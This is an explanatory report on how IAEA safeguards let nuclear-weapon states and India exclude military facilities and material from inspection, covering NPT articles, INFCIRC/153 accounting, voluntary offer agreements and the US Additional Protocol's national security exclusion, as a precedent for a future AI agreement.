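# Military Exclusions in IAEA Safeguards, and What They Would Permit in an AI Agreement

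## What IAEA safeguards cover, and whom they bind

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civil uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, use accounting, monitoring and inspections to track uranium and plutonium through a country's reactors, plants and stores. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and in 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states.

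IAEA safeguards agreements let states keep some military activity from inspectors. Five nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. Most other countries may withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards for a permitted military use, most obviously to fuel a submarine reactor. A government negotiating an international agreement on AI would probably want a similar exclusion, which is a reason to examine how the nuclear exclusions work.

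### Two classes of state

Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and which nearly every country has joined. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia (in the Soviet Union's place), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, and a later nuclear test does not make a country a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

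According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), Article I commits the nuclear-weapon states not to transfer nuclear explosives to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II commits the non-nuclear-weapon states not to make or receive them. In return, these states keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. To check compliance, Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards, but it does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states.

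### What Article III leaves out

Article II prohibits non-nuclear-weapon states from having nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, while Article III requires inspections only of nuclear material in peaceful activities. A non-nuclear-weapon state may therefore have a reactor in a warship, since the reactor is not an explosive device, and Article III does not require safeguards on its fuel, since the use is not peaceful. Such a use is usually called a non-proscribed military activity, and the IAEA glossary gives naval propulsion as its example. The treaty's export rule is also limited to peaceful uses. Members may not supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state "for peaceful purposes" unless safeguards apply to it, and on that wording the rule does not cover material supplied for military propulsion.

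Safeguards agreements contain the same gap. Nearly all of them follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Its first paragraph commits the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. The second gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to that material. Both paragraphs limit safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that the material is not diverted to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. Inspectors therefore have no mandate to check a country's nuclear programme for military uses in general.

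A state cannot simply start a naval fuel programme in the gap, though. Under INFCIRC/153, the full safeguards procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making into fuel, so the material for a submarine core will normally be under safeguards already, and the state has to remove it. Safeguards can end when material is used up, diluted past recovery, put into an alloy or a ceramic, or transferred to another country that takes responsibility for it. Small amounts can also be exempt, such as up to a kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Paragraph 14 allows removal for permitted military use and requires an arrangement between the state and the IAEA. Unlike material that leaves safeguards in most of the other ways, material removed under paragraph 14 may still be usable in a bomb.

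The NPT's drafters had a wider prohibition available. The IAEA's Statute, from 1956, obliges it to ensure as far as it can that its assistance does not "further any military purpose", and many bilateral supply contracts contain similar words. These commitments still apply alongside the NPT. A non-nuclear-weapon state that has made such a commitment about a particular batch of uranium cannot use that batch in a submarine, even though the NPT itself does not prohibit it.

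### Three kinds of agreement

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to have this type of agreement, which follows INFCIRC/153. It is comprehensive because it covers all the material that should be under safeguards, including any that the state has failed to declare. At the end of 2024 only three non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty had yet to bring such an agreement into force, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) congratulated Guinea and Somalia on doing so this year.

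Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA. Article III does not require them to accept safeguards, but they offered some civil facilities anyway, partly to answer the complaint that inspections would put other states' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Each state draws up a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects from it.

The remaining three states are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. They have item-specific agreements, which cover only the material, equipment and plants that the agreement names. Under the older and wider prohibition that applies here, the state may not use a listed item to further any military purpose. India therefore may not put safeguarded fuel into a submarine, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT could do so if it followed the procedure in paragraph 14. But India may use unlisted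 material for any purpose, including weapons, a freedom that no non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has.

### How ordinary safeguards work

Safeguards under a comprehensive agreement resemble a financial audit more than a police search. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them against what its inspectors can measure. INFCIRC/153 sets out the procedure in some detail, and a plant that makes reactor fuel is a convenient example.

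The process begins before any uranium arrives, when the state sends the IAEA design information on the plant's purpose, location, capacity, layout and material flow. The original rule required preliminary information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant, but since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors may visit to compare the design with the building. The IAEA uses the design information to divide the plant into material balance areas. Each is a space where the operator can determine how much material enters, leaves and is present at stocktaking.

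The model agreement lets states protect secrets even at this early stage. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a drawing is especially sensitive, IAEA staff can study it on the state's premises without taking it away. A state can also ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can in effect count what enters and leaves without watching what happens in between.

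Then come the accounts. The state sends an opening report on all its nuclear material, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that it reports each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the month's end. From time to time the operator stops and measures everything that is physically there, and the state reports the result as a material balance. The sum is simple:

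material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In an invented example, a plant starts the period with 400 kg of uranium-235, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, so its books show 420 kg. The stocktaking finds 418 kg. The missing 2 kg could be residue in the pipework, an error in the scales or a theft, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. The gap would cause little concern if the plant's measurements were accurate to within 3 kg, but would need explaining if they were accurate to within half a kilogram. The model therefore requires the IAEA to state the amount unaccounted for together with its limits of accuracy.

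INFCIRC/153's bookkeeping rules list shipments "for a non-safeguarded (non-peaceful) activity" among the permitted removals, and receipts from such an activity among the additions. Naval fuel that leaves by the proper route is therefore recorded as an ordinary subtraction rather than as missing material, and the plant's balance closes whatever happens to the fuel afterwards.

Inspectors check all this on site. Ad hoc inspections test the opening report and later changes to it. In routine inspections, inspectors compare reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements and samples, but they may go only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand with the state. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for most others, though it may make some routine visits unannounced. A site with no more than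 five "effective kilograms" of material (a unit that gives less weight to uranium at lower enrichment) gets at most one routine inspection a year. A reactor with more than that gets at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection with access to further places, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. In an urgent case, the IAEA's Board of Governors can demand action from the state.

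Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. Together with the inspectors' counts, they provide what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item is the same one they last measured and has not been touched since. This saves a lot of labour, because an inspector who finds the seal intact need not measure the contents again. But a break in the record is hard to repair. Once the cameras have been off for a year, inspectors know only what was there when the cameras stopped, and they must find and measure everything again.

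Finally, the IAEA draws a conclusion, whose wording depends on the state's agreement. Until the 1990s, inspectors looked almost entirely at material that states had declared. The discovery of Iraq's large secret programme in 1991 showed that this was inadequate. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement and gives the IAEA more information and wider access. For a state with both the agreement and the protocol, the IAEA can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Without the protocol, its conclusion covers only declared material. In 2024, the IAEA reached the stronger conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concludes only that material in selected facilities either stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for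 in the agreements".

### How much material matters, and how soon

No audit can account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA needs a measure of how much loss is dangerous. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material to explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, the IAEA need not prove that a bomb exists, only that material has left its declared use and the state cannot account for it.

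A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which one could not rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. The size depends on the material, and for uranium on its enrichment, the proportion of the isotope uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium has at least 20 per cent of it and low-enriched uranium has less. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* gives the IAEA's figures, along with the time within which inspectors aim to detect a loss:

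| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month; 3 months if irradiated |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month; 3 months if irradiated |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

The weights for uranium refer to the isotope uranium-235, so the total mass in a significant quantity depends on enrichment. It is about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment but 1.5 tonnes at 5 per cent. The goals for detection time differ because low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, which takes time and an enrichment plant. The detection time is longer for irradiated fuel than for fresh fuel because someone would first have to separate the weapon-usable material from highly radioactive waste.

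### Who finds the facts and who judges them

The Secretariat is the IAEA's staff. It carries out the inspections, evaluates the results and draws the yearly conclusions. It had some 2,500 people, about 270 of them safeguards inspectors, according to figures the US Department of Energy compiled around 2020. The Director General heads the Secretariat for a four-year term and reports to the Board of Governors.

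The Board is a political body of 35 member states. Thirteen of its seats go to the countries it deems most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference, where all members sit, elects the other 22. The Board decides whether a state has failed to comply with its agreement, and it can report the failure to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. It reported Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board may act when the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without finding that a diversion took place, so a state that shuts inspectors out gains no protection from the resulting lack of evidence.

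Iran's case shows the division of labour and how a comprehensive agreement treats a plea of national security. The Board asked the Director General for a full assessment of possible undeclared material, and he replied with the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In February 2026, after attacks on the country, Iran wrote that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable" and would conflict with its "essential security considerations" (IAEA 2026). The European Union answered in June that Iran could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. INFCIRC/153, the model text for comprehensive agreements, supports the European reading. It has no clause that lets a state suspend safeguards because it feels threatened. If unusual circumstances call for tighter limits on access, the state and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that still let inspectors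 do their job. Even so, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had previously tracked at several Iranian facilities, and it could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared.

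## How nuclear-weapon states keep military facilities out of their voluntary offers

Unlike Iran's agreement, the agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states let them keep inspectors out on grounds of national security. Each of these states leaves its military facilities out of its offer and can later withdraw material, or a whole facility, from safeguards.

### A quarrel about trade

In 1967, the draft NPT under negotiation at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee required safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community objected. According to the official history in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, they feared that inspections would interrupt the running of their plants and that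 inspectors with access to buildings and records would learn trade secrets, risks their American and British competitors would not face.

The negotiators tried to write inspections of nuclear-weapon states into the treaty and failed. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to persuading the large industrial countries to join. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson made an offer outside the treaty. Once safeguards applied under the NPT, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The United Kingdom announced a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan said publicly that the offers were important to them, which supports the Bureau's claim that the offers helped win acceptance of the treaty.

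The offers covered more facilities than the IAEA could afford to inspect. Nearly 50 governments negotiated the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, in a committee of the IAEA's Board in 1970 and 1971. They realised that the United States and the United Kingdom would have as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting every one would double the safeguards budget. A group of non-nuclear-weapon states led by Australia proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which the IAEA would fully inspect only the American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and would do less at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. The countries that wanted equal treatment therefore proposed inspection by sample themselves, and the nuclear-weapon states did not have to press them for it.

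The United States signed its voluntary offer agreement in November 1977, and it entered into force on 9 December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's announcement. By 1989 all five nuclear-weapon states had concluded one.

### The American agreement, step by step

Much of the American agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/288, copies INFCIRC/153. It had to, because inspections in America could show whether safeguards cause commercial disadvantage only if they resembled inspections in Japan. Article 3 therefore requires the IAEA to use the same procedures it uses for similar material in similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. The agreement differs from INFCIRC/153 mainly in its rules for which facilities come under safeguards and how they leave.

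Under Article 1(a) of its voluntary offer, the United States permits safeguards on nuclear material in all its facilities except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". The US government alone decides which facilities meet that description. Because of the words "associated with", this national security exclusion could cover more than weapons plants, such as a commercial factory that makes fuel for both power stations and the navy.

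Article 1(b) then requires a list of the facilities that remain, known as the eligible facilities list. The US Department of Energy's *List of Facilities Eligible for Safeguards* defines it as covering only facilities that contain nuclear material and have no such association. The first list, in 1980, had more than 200 entries. Some were commercial plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and others were Department of Energy sites that do not need an NRC licence. The list changes as plants open and close, and the government reviews each facility before adding it.

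The IAEA chooses from this list the facilities where it wants to apply safeguards. The United States cannot make the choice, but Article 2(c) requires the IAEA to take account of the American duty not to treat one domestic company worse than a similar competitor. In early 1981 the IAEA first selected two operating power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. About every two years until 1988, it replaced them with two different reactors and a different fuel plant.

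A selected facility is treated like any other safeguarded plant, with design information, material accounts and inspections. Under a lighter tier, set out in a protocol, the IAEA can pick further facilities from the list and require only the records and reports, without routine inspections. The protocol was a compromise. The Australian group had wanted every eligible facility to share the burden by at least filing design information and accounts, but the IAEA worried that so many reports would overwhelm its staff. By the end of 1984, the IAEA had selected, under one tier or the other, every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors.

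Inspectors use the same methods in the United States as in Japan, but their task is different. Under INFCIRC/153, they try to detect the diversion of material to nuclear explosives or to unknown purposes. Under Article 28 of the American agreement, they try to detect the withdrawal of material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". The agreement allows the United States to move safeguarded uranium to a weapons factory if it gives proper notice, so inspectors are not meant to detect such a move.

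### How material and facilities leave

Suppose the US government wants to withdraw 300 kg of enriched uranium from safeguards by moving it from a fuel plant the IAEA has selected to a naval fuel factory that is not on the list. Article 12 requires it to notify the IAEA in advance, and safeguards on the uranium end when it leaves the plant. Article 12 does not require the United States to state the purpose or return the uranium, and it does not let the IAEA refuse. The plant's accounts still balance because they record the removal of 300 kg. If the fuel plant were on the list but the IAEA had not selected it, Article 12 would not require advance notice.

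In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the same 300 kg would stay under safeguards until the government and the IAEA made an arrangement under paragraph 14, and the state could never lawfully use it in a weapon. The American agreement does not itself limit what the United States does with the uranium, although a promise to a foreign supplier still might.

Article 34 lets the United States remove an entire facility from its offer at any time by giving advance notice. If the IAEA has selected the facility, the notice must give the removal date and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside, and safeguards on that material end on the date the United States specifies. In "exceptional circumstances" the United States may skip the advance notice. If the IAEA has not selected the facility, the notice need only name the facility and the date. According to the Bureau of International Security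 and Nonproliferation, the right exists in case a civil facility takes on work of direct national security significance. Article 1(b) is broader and allows the United States to add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate".

The United States put the Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio on the list in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it the next month. It was the sort of plant the Australian group had in mind, with an advanced design and foreign competitors. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls unannounced, but only a limited number of times. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985 and removed the nuclear material in July, so the plant came off the list that month. A facility's absence from the list therefore does not always point to military work.

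The United States does accept some limits on what it can withdraw from safeguards. Article 22 of its voluntary offer agreement suspends safeguards under its older agreements with the IAEA while the new one is in force. In return, the material under safeguards must at least match, in amount and composition, what the older agreements would have covered. In August 1981, for instance, the IAEA selected a disused government research reactor that held some stored plutonium, and this satisfied an existing obligation to safeguard two kilograms of it.

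The obligation to give notice is also legally binding. If the United States moved material without giving notice, the Board of Governors could find non-compliance and report it, as it could for any other state, though the United States would veto any action in the UN Security Council. Either side can ask to modify the agreement so that it continues to serve its original purpose. If they cannot agree on the changes, either can end it on six months' notice. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, by contrast, lasts for as long as the state remains in the NPT.

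### Excluding some facilities or listing some

The IAEA Secretariat's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), prepared for the General Conference, compares the five nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offer agreements. All five follow the structure of INFCIRC/153 with the same inspection techniques, and let the state withdraw material or facilities for use "in the military cycle". They differ mainly in what they offer. The United States and the United Kingdom exclude only facilities of national security significance, while France, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and China offer the civil facilities that they choose to designate.

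A voluntary offer can cover every facility except those the government excludes, or only the facilities it lists. Either way the government writes a list, so the two forms can look identical to the IAEA, but they differ in what an omission implies. The United States uses the first form and makes exclusions for national security, so if it leaves out an operating civil reactor, it implies that the reactor has something to do with national security, and others can ask what. A state that uses the second form may run dozens of civil reactors and offer only one without implying anything about the rest. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice over data centres.

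The first form is therefore more informative if outsiders can see the list. The NRC publishes its part of the American list, so anyone can compare it with the licensed plants. But neither outsiders nor the IAEA can check the military reason for an exclusion.

The British offer belongs to the same group as the American one, but in some ways it goes further. The British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, according to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. It does so whether or not the IAEA has selected the facility, which is roughly what the Australian group wanted everyone to do.

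Like the United States, the United Kingdom can later withdraw facilities and material. ONR describes this as a right to withdraw them for reasons of national security, which is narrower than the American text, where Articles 12 and 34 require no reason. The IAEA's annual reports record no withdrawals from the selected British facilities in 2019 or 2022, but this finding covers only the few sites that the IAEA has selected. Material that left another British facility on offer would appear in ONR's accounts to the IAEA but would not affect the finding.

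The United Kingdom once shared safeguards work with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose inspectors check civil nuclear material in EU countries. Euratom safeguards in the United Kingdom ended when it left the EU, and its current agreement is directly with the IAEA.

Euratom still inspects France, which reported to the NPT review conference in 2022 that these inspections cover every French facility with civil nuclear material. A civil plant that the IAEA does not select may therefore still have international inspectors, so the short French list understates how much inspection takes place. However, countries outside the EU must rely on Euratom's account of the results.

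The Russian and Chinese offers have no such backstop. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024), part of a yearly Japanese review of states' nuclear policies, describes safeguards in Russia and China as more limited than in the other three nuclear-weapon states. France and China were still outside the NPT when the IAEA made its comparison, which notes that a special rule applied to such states. Their agreements would last until no usable material remained under safeguards or the state had withdrawn it. A state could in principle end such an agreement by emptying the facilities it covered.

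### How many facilities the IAEA selects

The table lists each offer's terms beside the facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, or held safeguarded material, in 2022. Hiroshima for Global Peace took the list of facilities from the IAEA's annual report.

| State | Form of the offer | Facilities under safeguards in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything except what it excludes | 1: a store |
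| United Kingdom | Everything except what it excludes | 3: an enrichment plant and two stores |
| France | Only what it lists | 3: a fuel fabrication plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | Only what it lists | 1: a store |
| China | Only what it lists | 2: a power reactor and an enrichment plant |

That makes ten facilities in five countries with some of the world's largest nuclear industries. The total was still ten in the IAEA's statements for 2023 and 2024, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). IAEA inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024, so the nuclear-weapon states accounted for less than one per cent. China's share has shrunk. In 2017 the IAEA had two Chinese power reactors under safeguards, and a list for 2018 from Hiroshima for Global Peace shows one power reactor, a research reactor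 and an enrichment plant. By 2022 the research reactor was no longer under safeguards either.

The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in the five nuclear-weapon states, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020) gives some figures for the plants the commission licenses. The United States had placed more than 250 of these plants on the eligible facilities list since 1980, and the IAEA had inspected twelve of them, fewer than one in twenty. Four were sending the IAEA accounting data at the time.

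This gap exists because the IAEA did not select the uninspected plants. The national security exclusion cannot explain it, because the US government had cleared all 250 plants for inspection. The exclusion determines which US facilities are off limits to inspectors, but most uninspected civil plants are left out because of the IAEA's own priorities.

Those priorities appear in the IAEA's report for 2019 (IAEA, 2020). When the IAEA chooses among eligible facilities, it considers whether a selection would meet a legal obligation that the state has under another agreement, whether inspectors would gain useful experience with new equipment or methods, and whether checking material before export would save money. For example, a shipment measured in France need not be fully verified again when it reaches a country with comprehensive safeguards. All three considerations help the IAEA with its work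 elsewhere, and none concerns the nuclear-weapon state's own military potential. Selecting facilities on that basis would seem to serve little purpose, since the state may withdraw the material whenever it likes.

### The IAEA's conclusion

Every year the IAEA draws a single conclusion for the five states. For 2024, it concluded that safeguarded material in the selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities" or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. The IAEA repeated this conclusion in its statement for 2025, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported in July 2026.

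The IAEA has changed the finding that supports its conclusion about nuclear-weapon states. In its statement for 2018, it reported no sign of "the diversion" of safeguarded material in these states. By the statement for 2020, it was instead reporting no sign of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards", and it kept this wording in the following years (IAEA, 2024). The later phrase is more accurate because diversion includes moving material to weapons, which a nuclear-weapon state may do after withdrawing the material from safeguards. Inspectors can establish only whether material left without the required declaration.

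The IAEA's conclusion would be true whether a store kept all its material or the state gave notice and sent all of it to a weapons plant. The IAEA sometimes adds more detail. For 2019 it reported no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It did not include China in that list, which suggests that some material did leave safeguards there. For 2022 it listed only France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which suggests that material left safeguards in both China and the United States.

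These omissions don't reveal how much material was withdrawn or where it went, and a withdrawal may have nothing to do with weapons. The IAEA can disclose little more. Article 5 of the American agreement forbids it to share what it learns, except for what the Board and certain staff need to know. It can publish even a summary of the material under safeguards only if both the Board and the United States consent. Notice of a withdrawal goes to the IAEA but not to other governments.

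The IAEA's conclusion does not cover the civil plants that the agency did not select or the military ones that the state did not offer. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, pointed out in its coverage of the 2023 statement that the IAEA does not have access to all nuclear facilities in the five states. The conclusion also gives no assurance that the state lacks undeclared nuclear material. That assurance is the most valuable thing the IAEA can offer about a non-nuclear-weapon state, where a secret enrichment plant would be a serious breach. The United States, by contrast, could build one for its weapons programme without breaching its safeguards agreement.

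### India's civil and military lists

India is outside the NPT but has also divided its nuclear facilities into civil and military ones. Like the nuclear-weapon states, it decided for itself which facilities counted as civil, in a separation plan published in 2006 as part of a nuclear deal with the United States. It then placed the civil facilities under an agreement with the IAEA, while the military ones remain closed to inspectors.

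India's agreement brings its designated civil facilities under safeguards, whereas a voluntary offer only makes facilities available for the IAEA to select. At the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, India had eleven power reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two stores under safeguards or containing safeguarded material. That made sixteen facilities, compared with ten in the five nuclear-weapon states combined.

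India has also accepted much firmer limits on using safeguarded material. The older IAEA model behind its agreement bans military use, and the IAEA's 1989 comparison describes how safeguards under this model follow the material. If a safeguarded reactor produces plutonium, the plutonium comes under safeguards too, as does any material later made from it. A plant that is not on the main list comes under safeguards for as long as it holds or processes safeguarded material, whereas in the United States a transfer to an unlisted plant ends safeguards on the material.

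Material may move to India's civil side, but it may not return to the military side while safeguards apply. The IAEA's conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan reflects this. It states that safeguarded items "remained in peaceful activities", without the alternative that they were withdrawn from safeguards. This is stronger than the conclusion for the nuclear-weapon states, although neither covers facilities outside the agreements. Imported uranium for India's civil reactors may help its weapons programme by freeing domestic uranium for its military reactors.

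### Whether the offers are symbolic

Many non-nuclear-weapon states regard the voluntary offers as a poor substitute for equal treatment. At the 2023 NPT preparatory meeting, the non-aligned countries again demanded that the nuclear-weapon states accept full-scope safeguards, which non-nuclear-weapon states must accept on all their peaceful nuclear activities. A country with one research reactor must account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors, while the United States has a single storage facility under safeguards and can remove the material after giving notice.

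The charge of discrimination is correct, but the discrimination originates in the NPT, which bans nuclear weapons for some states and not for others. No safeguards agreement could remove that inequality. Even if inspectors had access to every American nuclear site, they would have no weapons ban to verify there.

The usual reply to the charge that the offers are symbolic is that they were never meant to verify disarmament, and the American agreement supports this. Its preamble says the purpose is to encourage countries to join the NPT by showing that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. It acknowledges that this purpose would "differ necessarily" from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, and says the IAEA should spend no more on the agreement than this purpose requires. The offers leave out warhead factories, but nobody promised in 1967 to include them.

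But the offers have a mixed record on their actual purpose, which was commercial. In 1976 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA would choose facilities by the Australian criteria, advanced design and sensitivity to competition. In the 1980s the IAEA took the commercial aim seriously. It rotated inspections among American reactors, reached all the commercial fuel plants through one tier or the other, and entered a new centrifuge plant within weeks of its listing. The considerations for choosing facilities in the 2019 report, however, are mostly about the IAEA's own efficiency. By 2022 the only American facility in the table was a store, so no American reactor or fuel plant was under the full inspections whose burden the offer was meant to share. British, French and Chinese enrichment plants were still in the table. Judged by its commercial purpose, the American offer has become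 largely symbolic, while the British and French offers have rather more substance.

The IAEA inspects only a sample of American plants, partly because its budget is limited and partly because of the reasonable view that inspectors are more useful in countries that have promised not to build a bomb. The non-nuclear-weapon states proposed the sampling themselves, but it still leaves American plants with a lighter burden than Japanese ones.

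The United States once tried to use its agreement for something closer to disarmament. In September 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that it would place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards, to show that it was dismantling its weapons openly and irreversibly. Inspectors then began to check highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington state.

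Inspections could confirm that the material was in the store, but they could not make the change irreversible. Article 12 still allowed the United States to withdraw the material after giving notice. To make the change irreversible, the United States would have had to give up that right for this material, as India did for its civil facilities.

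## National security exclusions in the nuclear-weapon states' Additional Protocols

Under a voluntary offer agreement, inspectors visit facilities that hold nuclear material and that the government has cleared in advance. The Additional Protocol also gives them access to laboratories, workshops and other buildings where a secret weapons programme might leave traces. All five nuclear-weapon states have a protocol in force, and each changed the standard text. The United States stayed closest to that text but added a national security exclusion.

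### What the protocol adds for ordinary states

Iraq carried out some of its secret weapons work close to declared facilities that the IAEA was inspecting, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). Routine inspections did not extend to neighboring buildings. The Model Additional Protocol, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), gives inspectors access to such buildings.

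The protocol requires new declarations, many about things that involve no nuclear material. The state must report its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make equipment such as centrifuge rotor tubes, exports of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. The first declaration is due within 180 days, with updates every May.

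The IAEA calls the additional visits complementary access. Inspectors may ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, whether or not it holds nuclear material, and any declared workshop or laboratory elsewhere. They may also ask to take environmental samples, such as soil, water or dust wiped from a surface, at any other location they specify in the country. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' written notice with its reasons, but two hours is enough for another building on a site where inspectors are already working. It may not check the declarations mechanically or systematically, so it uses these visits for spot checks and to resolve specific questions.

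The protocol gives every state a right to managed access, or inspection under agreed limits. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety rules or to keep inspectors from learning things that would help someone build a bomb. But the limits must still allow inspectors to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement concludes a protocol, it must accept all of these terms. By the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, but Brazil did not.

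### Why secrecy became harder to protect

Even inspections of listed facilities worried the American government. The DTIRP Treaty Information Center's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a Defense Department guide, describes the loss of classified and proprietary information to inspectors as the main security concern. But at a listed facility inspectors mostly check quantities of material, and they can weigh a container of uranium without learning what it is for. A workshop with no nuclear material has no quantities to check, so inspectors have to look at the equipment and the work, which may be what the state wants to hide. Environmental samples are an even greater problem for the state, because dust can carry traces from a neighbouring building or from work that ended years ago.

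Nuclear-weapon states have a further difficulty because they often do civil and military research on the same sites. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) notes that the United States must separate civil from military work before it declares activities at its national laboratories. Inspectors also come from many countries, so a government that let them see weapons work might breach its duty under Article I of the NPT not to help others build nuclear weapons. The foreword to the Model Additional Protocol allows for this by letting each nuclear-weapon state choose the measures it thinks would help non-proliferation and be consistent with Article I.

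Because the United States may lawfully have undeclared nuclear material, the Senate Committee thought the IAEA would have little to discover there. The US government told the IAEA that it expected the agency to request access only where a visit would help safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states.

### How the American exclusion works

The United States signed its protocol in June 1998. It accepted every provision of the Model Additional Protocol and added two paragraphs to Article 1. Under Article 1(b), the protocol applies except where it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to locations or information associated with them. Article 1(c) gives the United States an extra right to use managed access for the same activities, locations and information.

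Article 1(b) does not settle who decides whether an activity qualifies. In its *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department claims "sole discretion" for the United States and leaves each decision to the department whose secrets are at stake. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the government could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation". In his view, the IAEA had no right to challenge it. The American ambassador had already written to the IAEA in April 2002 that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of its rights under Article 1.

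Under a defence procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, a programme manager who wants to keep inspectors away from a contractor's work must send a written justification to the department's treaty office. The rule does not require anyone to send the justification to the IAEA.

The government can use the exclusion at several stages. It can leave a location out of its declaration, which also puts the location beyond most of the IAEA's access rights, because these apply to declared places. It can refuse entry when the IAEA requests access, or admit inspectors but forbid a particular technique. The State Department gives the example of forbidding inspectors to take samples at sites that make or once made nuclear weapons.

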